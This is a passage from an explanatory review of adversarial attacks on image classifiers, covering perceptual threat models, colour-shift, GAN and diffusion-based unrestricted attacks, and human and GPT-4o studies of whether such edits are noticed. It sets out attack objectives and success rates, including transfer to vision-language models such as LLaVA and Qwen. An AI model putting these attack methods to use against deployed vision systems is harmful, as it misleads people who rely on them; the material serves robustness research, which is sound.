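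Some results count against the charge of circularity. Manifold regularisation does not use LPIPS, yet on CIFAR-10 it did almost as well under LPA as the best PAT classifier. A defence can therefore do comparatively well on this test without having trained on the metric. Under PPGD, though, the PAT classifier did far better, scoring 26.6% against 8.7% for manifold regularisation.

### Evidence from outside the metric

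Human judgements are one possible way out of the circularity, because researchers can use them to check the metric against something other than a network. But Laidlaw and colleagues' threat model leaves out the channel weights that LPIPS learned from human judgements, so human data influenced it only through the choice of network and bound. The metric also agrees less with people when an attack searches hard for images that exploit it, as LPA showed by producing visible changes.

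PAT's higher union accuracy against the five ImageNet-100 attacks defined without LPIPS is better evidence, because errors in LPIPS could not have made that test easier. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that nearly every image vulnerable to an L2 or warping attack was vulnerable to LPA too, so the learned distance covers much of what those attacks can do.

However, these tests can detect only one of the two kinds of harm. All five attacks are meant to preserve the true class, so a classifier that ignores real evidence can do well on all of them. PAT lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-100 photographs from 89.1% with ordinary training to 72.6%. Excessive invariance might explain part of that loss, but L2 training lowered accuracy nearly as much, so the drop is not specific to the learned distance. Detecting excessive invariance requires images whose true class has changed, labeled by people.

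A defender of LPIPS can also reply that a threat model need not be exact to be useful. Tramèr and colleagues prove a result that supports this reply. They call a distance *aligned* with the true labels if, for every image x, all images of x's class are closer to x than any image of another class. With such a distance, a classifier could label every image correctly by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, which is the problem that robustness research is trying to solve.

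A threat model only needs a bound within which images keep their class and which includes most of the changes that people would not notice. Its distance does not have to place every pair of images from the same class closer together than images from different classes. Even the true perceptual distance does not do this, since a photograph of a goldfinch looks more like the same photograph with a pineapple pasted over the bird than like a goldfinch in another garden. A rough distance with a tight bound may be good enough.

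How much error is tolerable depends on how the metric is used. Researchers can choose training images with a rough metric and still use independent attacks to test whether the training helped. But if the final score or a certificate relies on the same metric, its errors directly affect the result.

### Projected displacement

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose a threat model that needs no trained network in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They judge a change by whether it moves the image towards another class, not by whether people can see it. They call a direction *unsafe* if moving the image far enough in that direction produces an image of another class.

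Let u be an unsafe direction of length 1, and let g(x, u) be the distance from x to the edge of its class in that direction. The projected displacement of a change δ is:

d_PD(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) ]

The term ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far δ goes in the direction u, and dividing by g gives this as a fraction of the distance to the edge. The result depends on the direction of δ as well as its size, so δ and −δ can have very different values.

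If x + δ belongs to another class, then δ itself points in an unsafe direction and goes past the edge, so its value is more than 1. A bound of 1 therefore never permits a change of class, and a perfect classifier has perfect robust accuracy. In the two-pixel example, changing (0.6, 0.9) to (0.6, 0.1) moves the image 0.8 in a direction where the edge is 0.5 away. The value is at least 1.6, so the new threat model excludes the dark image that the one-pixel metric allowed.

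The guarantee works in one direction only, because the bound also excludes some harmless changes. For example, changing (0.6, 0.9) to (1.0, 0.3) leaves the image bright, but it lowers the second pixel by 0.6. This gives a value of at least 1.2, so the bound excludes the change.

The exact formula also has a circularity problem of its own, because finding the edges of the classes requires a perfect classifier. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore estimate the edges from training images. They store 50 representative images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and treat the line from x to each stored image z of another class as an unsafe direction. They place the edge at a fraction β of the distance to z:

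d_PD(x, δ) = max over stored z of [ max(⟨δ, z − x⟩, 0) / (β · ‖z − x‖²) ]

They set β to one half, which gives a bound of 1 a simple meaning. For each z, the condition becomes 2⟨δ, z − x⟩ ≤ ‖z − x‖². Adding ‖δ‖² to both sides and rearranging gives:

‖δ‖ ≤ ‖(x + δ) − z‖

The threat model permits an altered image if its L2 distance from the original is no greater than its L2 distance from any stored image z of another class.

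Each stored image adds one flat boundary, so the permitted set is convex. This makes attacks much easier to run than under LPIPS. Doubling a change doubles its value, so an attacker can return to the set by scaling the change down. To find the nearest permitted image, the attacker can instead project repeatedly onto whichever boundary the image violates most.

### Comparison with DreamSim

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether the new measure, projected displacement, separates harmless changes from class-changing ones. The harmless changes were 30 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. To change the class, they replaced the whole photograph with one from another class. No L∞ limit could exclude the replacements without also excluding many corruptions. Limits on either DreamSim or projected displacement could exclude the replacements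 while permitting most corruptions.

The two measures differ on which corruptions are harmless. The table gives values for one photograph of a lionfish under severe corruption. The header shows the limits that Muthukumar and colleagues used to separate low values from high ones.

| Change | L∞ (limit 0.5) | DreamSim (limit 0.25) | Projected displacement (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement from another class | 0.90 | 0.64 | 3.30 |
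| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Brightening | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

Projected displacement permits the noise that DreamSim excludes, probably because random noise does not move the picture towards any particular photograph. It excludes the brightening that DreamSim permits. Brightening the picture moves it towards every brighter picture in the collection, even though it still shows a lionfish.

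Muthukumar and colleagues do not offer the measure as a replacement for perceptual metrics. They consider two-alternative forced choice tests irrelevant to it because it is not meant to rank two harmless changes by how visible they are.

### What the alternative depends on

Muthukumar and colleagues object to learned metrics because attackers can fool them, but their comparison with DreamSim used ordinary corruptions and whole replacements. It did not include a search for class-changing images with a low projected displacement. Such images are probably easy to find, because the practical formula still relies on L2 distance. With β at one half, it implies:

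d_PD(x, δ) ≤ 2‖δ‖ / (distance from x to the nearest stored image of another class)

Because of this limit, faint noise with a small L2 size cannot have a high value, so the measure avoids the large false differences that attacks produce in LPIPS and DreamSim. But a small change that alters the class cannot have a high value either. Tramèr and colleagues' change from a goldfinch to a pineapple had an L2 size of 19. With a bound of 1, the threat model would permit it if every stored photograph of another class were at least 38 away. Two 224 × 224 photographs are 38 apart when their colour values typically differ by about a tenth of the range, and photographs of unrelated scenes usually differ by more. The threat model would therefore probably treat the pineapple as a harmless version of the goldfinch.

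More training images would help only if some of them were close to such edits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute excessive invariance partly to the lack of these in-between images in standard datasets. Projected displacement gets its class boundaries from the same kind of dataset, so it can have the same gaps as the classifier it tests.

The permitted set may also extend very far in directions that don't lead towards any stored image. When Muthukumar and colleagues tested classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, they added an L∞ limit of 16/255. Every classifier was more accurate under both limits than under the L∞ limit alone, with the best rising from 25% to 32% and another from 4% to 17%. They take this as a sign that the projected displacement limit removes unsafe changes, but adding a second limit can only shrink the permitted set, so true robust accuracy could not have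 fallen. Their projected displacement limit was also 16/255, which stops a change about 3% of the way to any stored image, long before most images would change class. They also ran a standard L∞ attack and then moved its results into the smaller set, so an attack designed for both limits might succeed more often.

Two extensions add information about the task. One counts only changes inside a mask that marks the main object, which reduced the value of one background change from 1.4 to 0. The other gives more weight to confusion between similar classes. Both make the definition depend on trained networks again, since the masks come from an image-segmentation network and the class weights depend partly on DreamSim.

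## How do attacks work when no distance limit is set?

An attack without a distance limit needs some other way to keep the image recognisable. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed accepting any image as long as human judges agreed on what it showed. Most later attacks replace the judges with information about what pictures normally look like. The first of these used a few facts about colour, and more recent ones use generative models, which are networks trained to produce realistic images.

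### A contest with human judges

Brown and colleagues designed a contest in which models had to decide whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle. Attackers had full access to each defending model and could submit an altered photograph, a rotated one, or an untouched one that happened to confuse the model. An attack succeeded if every judge agreed that the picture unambiguously showed one of the two and the model confidently chose the other. The requirement that judges be unanimous replaced the bound ε, because it ruled out pictures whose class had become unclear, even if the change was small.

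A model could also abstain, even on every adversarial image, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs without a mistake. One confident error broke a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool. These rules are easier than a test of robust accuracy because a model may abstain on anything strange, but harder because one failure in 90 days of attempts is enough to lose.

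The contest's warm-up used three fixed attacks, two that made small pixel changes and one that rotated and shifted the image. The project's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the results. In September 2018, a standard ImageNet classifier scored 1.6% and 4.0% against the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% against all three attacks, and the organisers wrote that they were preparing to launch the main contest. Good First Issue's listing of the project, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, dates the last code change to September 2020, and no record of the main contest appears to exist. The published scores therefore cover only fixed, restricted attacks.

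Human judging is also slow, and Brown and colleagues planned to limit each team to ten submissions a day. A later contest, described by Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, used people only in the final. Its first two stages multiplied three automatic scores:

- the share of altered ImageNet photographs that fooled the target networks
- a naturalness score based on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two whole collections of images by the statistics of their activations in a network
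- a similarity score based on LPIPS, which stopped contestants from submitting unrelated pictures

The winning team used an ordinary L∞ attack. For each photograph, it tried seven bounds, from 4/255 to 64/255, and stopped at the first that fooled a separate set of networks. The runner-up had scored only 42 in the first stage, while the rest of the final top five had scored between 71 and 88. The automatic score was a poor guide to the human ranking, although teams may have changed their methods between stages.

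### Changing colours and attributes

People tend to name objects by their shape more than their colour. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, built an attack on this tendency. They describe each pixel by its hue (its place on the colour wheel), its saturation (how strong the colour is) and its value (how bright it is), and then apply:

hue′ = (hue + a) mod 1,  saturation′ = saturation + b, clipped to between 0 and 1,  value′ = value

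The numbers a and b are the same for every pixel, so a red car may turn green, but its outline and shading stay. The attack tries random pairs of numbers until the classifier makes a mistake, up to 1,000 times. It starts with hue alone and allows larger changes in saturation as it goes on. It needs no gradients, only the classifier's answers. On CIFAR-10 the results were as follows:

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Colour-shifted images |
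|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images too | 89.9% | 69.1% |

A single random change of hue made the ordinary VGG16 misclassify more than 14% of images. Training against pixel noise gave almost no protection, but training on the same kind of colour shift gave a lot.

Hosseini and Poovendran did not test whether people still label the images correctly. Whether they do probably depends on the class. A blue horse is still a horse, but a goldfinch's yellow colour helps to distinguish it from other small birds.

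*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) criticises the colour-shifted images as unrealistic and instead chooses colours with a neural network trained to colour black-and-white photographs from hints, which are the correct colours at a few points. The attack, cAdv, adjusts the hints and the mask that controls where they apply so that the coloured photograph fools the classifier. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), cAdv concentrates on groups of colours with relatively high entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With 50 hints and full access to the classifier, cAdv fooled ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on 99.8% of images and VGG-19 on all of them.

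Other colour attacks treat each region of the image according to what it shows. ColorFool protects sky, water, plants and people, where odd colours are easy to notice, and recolours everything else at random. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) replaces this hand-made list with a library of natural colour distributions and uses it to guide the recolouring of every region. It then refines the result with the gradients of a surrogate, a network the attacker controls and uses in place of the target.

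An attack can also edit a single attribute. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes SemanticAdv (Qiu and colleagues, 2020) as changing features such as the hair colour in a portrait. The perceptual threat model excludes this attack because anyone who compared the two portraits would see the change, though a viewer who saw only the edited one might suspect nothing. The edited attribute must also be irrelevant to the classifier's task. A new hair colour doesn't change the correct answer for a classifier that identifies people, but it does for one that identifies hair colour.

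### Generating an image from scratch

All these attacks start from an existing picture. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped that requirement too in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They allowed any image that people and the classifier label differently, with no original to measure a distance from. In their example, an attacker makes a new stop sign in a different font or size instead of putting stickers on an old one.

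To find such images, Song and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator, g, turns a list of random numbers z and a class label y into a picture, while a second network tries to tell the generated pictures from real ones. An auxiliary classifier, c, learns to recognise the class. Once the GAN is trained, the attacker fixes y, say at the digit 3, and looks for a z that minimises:

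−log f(wrong label | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (how far z has strayed from its starting point) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y))

Here f( · | · ) is the probability that the attacked classifier assigns to a label. The first term rewards pictures that fool this classifier. The second keeps z near a random starting point, so that different starts produce different pictures. The third favours pictures that the auxiliary classifier still recognises as a 3.

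Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers that came with certificates against L∞ changes of up to 0.1. For each classifier they generated 1,000 pictures of every digit, all of which it misread. The remaining question was whether people saw the intended digit. Five online workers labelled each picture, with the option of rejecting it, and the majority decided. (On ordinary MNIST digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.)

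| Attacked classifier | Most that any attack within the certified bound could achieve | Generated pictures that people read as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues' | 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Kolter and Wong's | 5.8% | 88.8% |

The certificates remain valid, as Song and colleagues point out, because they cover only small changes to existing digits.

Without the human check, the attack would have appeared to succeed every time. For pictures meant to show a 1, workers agreed with the intended label on only 48.3% and 57.3% for the two classifiers, compared with more than 80% for every other digit. The auxiliary classifier was meant to prevent such failures, but *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that a picture can pass it and still look unrealistic to people.

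### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at each of many steps. Most of the models used in these attacks work in a latent space, where an image is represented in a compressed form that a decoder turns back into pixels.

To attack an existing photograph, an attacker usually runs the model's denoising process backwards for a few steps to get a partly noisy latent, changes that latent, and then uses the model to remove the noise. The denoising steps tend to turn the change into natural-looking detail instead of visible noise.

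DiffAttack disrupts the diffusion model's cross-attention maps, which link the words of a text prompt to parts of the picture, so that the model itself no longer locates the labelled object. It keeps the self-attention maps, which link parts of the picture to one another, close to the originals to preserve the picture's structure. ACA searches the latent space for a point whose decoded picture the classifier misclassifies. It relies on the assumption that points the model can decode correspond to natural images.

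### A distance written as a probability

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2024) give a more general account of such attacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, write it as a product of two factors:

p(x̃) ∝ exp(−c · L(x̃, wrong label)) × exp(−d(x, x̃))

The first factor is large when the victim, the classifier under attack, mislabels the altered image x̃, because the loss L is then small. The second is large when x̃ is close to the original x. An attack draws images at random from this distribution, so it mostly produces images that are close to the original and that the victim mislabels.

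Suppose image A has a loss of 1 and a distance of 2, while image B has a loss of 3 and a distance of 0.5. With c = 1, the exponent is −3 for A and −3.5 for B, so A is about 1.6 times as likely as B. With c = 0.5, the exponent is −2.5 for A and −2 for B, so B is about 1.6 times as likely as A.

The most likely image minimises c · L + d, the kind of penalised objective that Demiguise uses with LPIPS. The advantage of the probabilistic form is that the second factor no longer needs a distance formula, since any model that can distinguish likely images from unlikely ones can supply it. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik learn this factor from versions of the original altered in ways that keep its meaning. This relies on human judgement about which alterations keep the meaning. If the altered versions include shifted copies, a shifted image counts as close, however much its pixels differ.

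A diffusion model that reconstructs the original can serve the same purpose. At each step, the attack nudges the model's prediction in the direction that lowers L, and the model continues from the adjusted prediction.

### Attacking a model from outside

These methods need the victim's gradients. An attacker who lacks them can use a surrogate's instead. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, improved such transfer attacks by making it practical to optimise through more denoising steps. The usual gradient calculation stores the latent from every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. IDATA keeps two linked copies of the latent and updates them in a way that it can undo exactly. In simplified form, with latents a and b and functions g and h, one step is:

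a′ = a + g(b),  b′ = b + h(a′)

To reverse a step, the attack first computes b = b′ − h(a′) and then a = a′ − g(b). This works even if g and h are not invertible. The attack can therefore recompute earlier latents when it needs them, which reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

IDATA also limits its changes to the low-frequency part of the latent, which holds broad shapes rather than fine texture. In a test without the invertible steps, this restriction lowered the average LPIPS distance from 0.162 to 0.143 and the success rate from 67.1% to 64.4%.

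The table shows how often six networks misclassified images made to fool ResNet-50, along with the average for all ten networks tested besides ResNet-50. ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers, which use attention, and Mixer-B is built from fully connected layers.

| Attack | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt | ViT-B | Swin-B | Mixer-B | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 19.5% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 4.1% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
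| cAdv | 48.2% | 46.8% | 21.0% | 36.9% | 24.7% | 48.3% | 40.9% |
| ACA | 67.7% | 69.4% | 53.0% | 57.0% | 54.9% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| DiffAttack | 75.6% | 69.0% | 59.0% | 51.2% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.9% |
| IDATA | 78.8% | 71.3% | 62.2% | 53.7% | 59.3% | 55.9% | 62.7% |

The diffusion attacks transfer much better than cAdv, whose near-perfect success depended on access to the model it attacked. IDATA's lead is small. It also has the lowest LPIPS distance in this test (0.133, against 0.137 for DiffAttack and 0.378 for ACA), but this is only weak evidence that its changes are harder to see, because the attack minimises LPIPS as part of its loss.

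The attack by Chen, Cheng and colleagues sends trial images to the victim and uses the probabilities the victim returns, so it needs no surrogate. At each of the last few denoising steps, it makes small random changes to the latent and checks which ones raise the probability of a wrong class. It combines these results into an estimate of the best direction and moves the latent that way before the diffusion model takes its next step.

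The experiments covered eleven networks and used up to 720 queries per image. The table shows the networks' accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. APA-GC is a transfer attack that combines gradients from several diffusion steps. The attack in the last row estimates the direction with NES, a standard method.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt | ViT-B | Swin-B | Mixer-B | All eleven |
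|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural Color Fool* | 47.0% | 56.1% | 77.6% | 66.9% | 74.1% | 53.5% | 58.4% |
| DiffAttack | 37.5% | 34.5% | 47.8% | 45.7% | 40.2% | 36.6% | 39.4% |
| ACA | 38.5% | 32.8% | 47.7% | 44.7% | 45.8% | 31.7% | 38.6% |
| APA-GC | 12.8% | 12.4% | 24.0% | 21.0% | 21.2% | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Queries during denoising (NES) | 11.5% | 5.2% | 23.1% | 13.5% | 21.6% | 5.5% | 12.6% |

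Without an attack, the networks' average accuracy was 89.4%. The best version of the query attack reduced it to 12.1%. The comparison favours this attack because the others have no access to the target network's outputs. Adversarial training hardly helped, as the average accuracy of four adversarially trained networks fell from 83.2% to 9.6%.

When the diffusion model also steered the picture towards the victim's second-choice class, average accuracy fell from 12.1% to 6.1%, but the FID rose from 59.6 to 67.4, which indicates less natural images. Chen, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering can add features of the other class. If a picture of a dog gains some wolf features, the answer "wolf" is no longer entirely wrong. As an alternative, they slightly change the numerical form of the text prompt. With half as many queries spent on the latent, this lowered accuracy from 21.3%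 to 15.4% and raised the FID by only 0.7.

People did not check the images' labels in either set of tests, as they did for Song and colleagues, so some images counted as successful attacks may have truly changed class.

### Starting from a description

InSUR, the attack in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), starts from a text description rather than a photograph. It has to produce a picture that fits the description but that a classifier gets wrong.

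Early denoising steps determine much of the picture, but the latent is still too noisy at that stage for a classifier to label. InSUR therefore makes a rough forecast of the finished picture in up to four large steps and uses it to choose the next change. On a test with broad categories, images built against ViT-B fooled the classifiers 60.1% of the time with the longest forecast and 43.3% without one.

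Deciding what counts as success is also harder when there is no original. Hu and colleagues use two safeguards:

- *Broader labels.* Calling a great white shark a tiger shark does not count in their stricter test, because both are sharks. The classifier has to leave the broader category.
- *An unattacked twin.* The generator also produces a similar picture without the attack. The attack counts only if the classifier labels the twin correctly.

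With ViT-B as the surrogate, InSUR succeeded on 69.7% of images in the ordinary test and 55.4% in the stricter one. VENOM, an earlier diffusion attack, succeeded on about 40% in both. These rates are averages over ResNet-50, ResNet-152, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-T, Inception-v3 and Swin-B.

The attacks transferred less well to models that answer questions about pictures. When asked to choose between a police car, an ambulance, a taxi and a school bus, LLaVA-1.5-7B chose wrongly on 22% of the images and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 35%. Both models are small, so these results are weak evidence about larger ones.

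### A generator as the judge

In the GAN and diffusion attacks, what a network has learned about normal pictures determines which pictures are allowed, as LPIPS did in the neural perceptual threat model. This test can also be wrong. It can accept a picture whose class has changed, as happened with many of Song and colleagues' 1s, or exclude legitimate pictures that are unlike the network's training data, including some that would fool the classifier.

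An attack can fool the diffusion model that generates the picture as well as the classifier. Hu and colleagues warn that when an attack computes gradients through the whole denoising process, it becomes hard to tell which of the two it has fooled. If it has fooled the diffusion model, the picture may no longer match its description. Checking the match with another network, such as CLIP, would limit the test to images on which that network is reliable. Hu and colleagues therefore compare each picture with its counterpart using measures such as LPIPS, which they consider easier to trust for small local differences.

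Several of these attacks also restrict distance in another way. IDATA penalises LPIPS, and Pan and colleagues chose the number of denoising steps to keep the LPIPS distance at or below 0.14. Chen, Cheng and colleagues cap the L∞ size of each latent change at 0.1, while InSUR limits the L2 distance from the twin's latent. Fazlija and colleagues still count attacks with latent limits as unrestricted, because the pixels can change freely. The visual effect of a latent distance of 0.1 depends on the decoder and on the denoising steps that follow.

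## Do people notice unrestricted attacks?

People easily notice unrestricted attacks when they are looking for edited pictures. In the most careful test so far, Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate images made by six colour and diffusion attacks. On average, people rated the images from every attack as far less real than untouched photographs. But someone who spots an edit may still recognise the object, and separate studies suggest that people often do.

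### The SCOOTER study

Fazlija and colleagues call their method SCOOTER. Under their definition, an unrestricted attack succeeds if it meets three conditions:

1. People give the altered image the same label as the original.
2. The classifier gives it a wrong label.
3. People rate altered images as about as real as untouched photographs, with average ratings that differ by no more than a tolerance Δ.

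The third condition is stricter than the rules of Brown and colleagues' contest, where an obviously edited picture could win if the judges agreed on what it showed. It is looser than the perceptual threat model, because nobody compares an altered image with its original. An attack could replace the whole background and still pass if the result looked like a real photograph.

The study used 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each showing a single ImageNet object, without watermarks or filters. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose a defended network because faint noise is enough to fool an undefended one, and they wanted a harder test of whether attacks can stay hidden.

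A separate group of 50 to 74 participants judged each attack. Every participant rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They first had to pass a colour-blindness test and find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The main task contained six attention checks, such as a picture with written instructions to choose a particular answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two. The first group's results include only 74 of the 128 people invited.

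### Why invisibility needs an equivalence test

An ordinary significance test checks whether two averages differ. If it finds no difference, there may be none, or there may be too few raters to detect one. Treating "no significant difference" as proof that an attack is invisible would therefore reward researchers for recruiting fewer raters.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap between the two averages is larger than Δ, and the data have to rule that out at both ends:

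−Δ < μ(real) − μ(altered) < Δ

At the usual 5% level, the equivalence test passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and a small study finds a gap of 0.1, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.7. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the equivalence test fails because the gap could be as large as 0.7. If a larger study narrows the interval to between 0.05 and 0.15, the equivalence test passes, and the ordinary test detects a difference that is too small to matter.

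Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 after simulating 50 million random groups of 50 participants for each of the first three attacks. In the most variable case, the average rating of untouched photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. A tolerance of 0.2 therefore roughly covers the chance variation in this average.

### All six attacks failed

The colour shift in the first row is Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, which changes the hue and saturation of the whole picture.

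| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Altered images | Untouched photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

A very small study would fail an equivalence test even if people saw no difference, so failure alone does not prove that they saw one. Here, though, even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance.

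Images from AdvPP, the probabilistic attack by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, came closest to passing as untouched photographs. The attack also made people doubt real photographs. Participants in its group rated them at only 0.59 and spent about 8 seconds on each image, compared with 6 or 7 seconds in the colour and DiffAttack groups. The ACA group showed the same pattern.

AdvPP's rating covers only the images that fooled the classifier, about 240 of the 2,966, and those photographs may have been the easiest to attack. Natural Color Fool succeeded on about 2,730.

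Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the classifier does not correlate with how well it escapes notice. In their figures, however, the more successful attacks tend to be more visible. The rank correlation between success rate and visibility is 0.83 across the six attacks, although six are too few to establish a trade-off.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik found a similar trade-off within AdvPP in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023). Participants saw a photograph beside a computer-modified version and tried to pick the modified one. Putting more weight on fooling an ordinary ResNet-50 raised the attack's success rate from 84.5% to 91.3%, but the share of pairs in which people picked the wrong picture fell from 31.2% to 25.4%. Guessing would give 50%.

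Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, a variant of the winning entry in the ImageNet contest, with 50 more participants. The attack was built on other networks, without access to the target, and fooled the target on only 108 photographs (3.6%). People gave those images an average score of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for untouched photographs. The attack also failed the equivalence test.

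### Can automated judges replace the raters?

Natural Color Fool, the attack that people found easiest to spot, scored best on some automated measures. It had the best Fréchet distance of the six attacks (147, compared with 1,865 for AdvPP, the worst) and came first in a combined ranking over eight measures.

The number of images may explain part of this result. Estimates of Fréchet distance tend to be too high for small collections, and AdvPP had less than a tenth as many images as Natural Color Fool. Kernel distance, another way to compare collections, has a standard estimator without this bias. By kernel distance, the colour shift and AdvPP were the best two, the same pair that people rated highest. But Natural Color Fool came third and DiffAttack last, so the full ranking differed from the human one.

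Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 metrics that compare each altered image with its original. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between a metric's scores and people's average ratings of the individual images. A positive value means that the metric tends to agree with people. TOPIQ, a neural network that estimates image quality, did best overall:

| Attack | Ratings per image, on average | Best of the 15 metrics | TOPIQ |
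|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 8.8 | 0.46 (TOPIQ) | 0.46 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | 0.17 (PieAPP) | −0.06 |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.7 | 0.15 (PSNR) | 0.13 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.27 (TOPIQ) | 0.27 |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.14 (TOPIQ) | 0.14 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.10 (TOPIQ) | 0.10 |

LPIPS was among the 15 metrics but did not have the highest correlation for any attack. Its correlation was therefore at most 0.46 for the colour shift and at most 0.27 for the others. The study did not include DreamSim or DISTS.

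These correlations are far below the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues reported for LPIPS, but that figure is based on averages over groups of images rather than on individual images. Their participants also judged whether two images differed, while SCOOTER's judged whether a single image looked edited. An image can look natural and still be very different from its original, so even a perfect measure of difference might correlate poorly with SCOOTER's ratings.

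Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlations. Natural Color Fool images received only one or two ratings each, which is too few to estimate well how an image looks to people, so no metric could score close to 1 on that attack. AdvPP images received about ten ratings each, so noise does not explain the low correlations for that attack.

Researchers still rely on such metrics. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses six of them, including SSIM and LPIPS, to assess "human imperceptibility", and SCOOTER tested five of the six. SCOOTER's low correlations may not hold for that attack, which concentrates its perturbations in important parts of the picture instead of recolouring or regenerating it.

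### Vision-language models as judges

Fazlija and colleagues also gave the images to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a prompt based on the participants' instructions. Having it rate a full set of 2,966 altered images would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study of one attack. In the table, a rating counts as correct if it is positive for an untouched photograph or negative for an altered one.

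| Images | Average human rating | Average GPT-4o rating | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| Colour shift | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |

GPT-4o missed most of the AdvPP images, so it is unreliable for judging individual pictures from the subtlest attack. It was more useful for judging an attack as a whole. On average, it rated AdvPP images 1.31 points below untouched photographs, a larger gap than people's 1.11, so a researcher comparing the averages would still have concluded that AdvPP is detectable.

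These results date from 2025. Newer models may do much better, but no published study appears to have repeated the comparison with them. In *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 60 perturbed image-text pairs alongside three human experts. The paper reports only the average over all six raters, so readers cannot tell whether the models agreed with the experts.

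*DifFRACT* (2026) compares a newer model, Qwen3.6, with people, but on what generated pictures show rather than whether someone has edited them. In four of five experiments with three annotators, the model's answers matched each annotator's about as often as the annotators' answers matched one another's. The model did worse on the subtler question of whether a reflection had disappeared. One annotator answered yes for 44 of 85 pictures, while the model answered yes for 16.

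### How demanding was the test?

SCOOTER's participants were unusually alert to edits. They had signed up for a study called "How good are you at detecting modified images?" The instructions listed unnatural colours and overly sharp edges as signs of editing, and several of the attacks leave exactly these traces. Participants could also earn a place on a leaderboard for correct answers. People who saw the same pictures without warning would probably notice fewer of the edits.

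The choice of classifier probably made the edits more visible too, because an attack has to make larger changes to fool a network that resists small ones. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues report in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) that reliable attacks on robust networks leave visible artefacts.

*SemanticAdv* (2019) reports a similar result for edited portraits. Participants saw an original portrait and an edited one and chose the more reasonable-looking. They chose the edited one in 45% of trials when the attack targeted a face-recognition system with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and in 39% when the rate was below 1 in 10,000, a stricter setting that is harder to fool.

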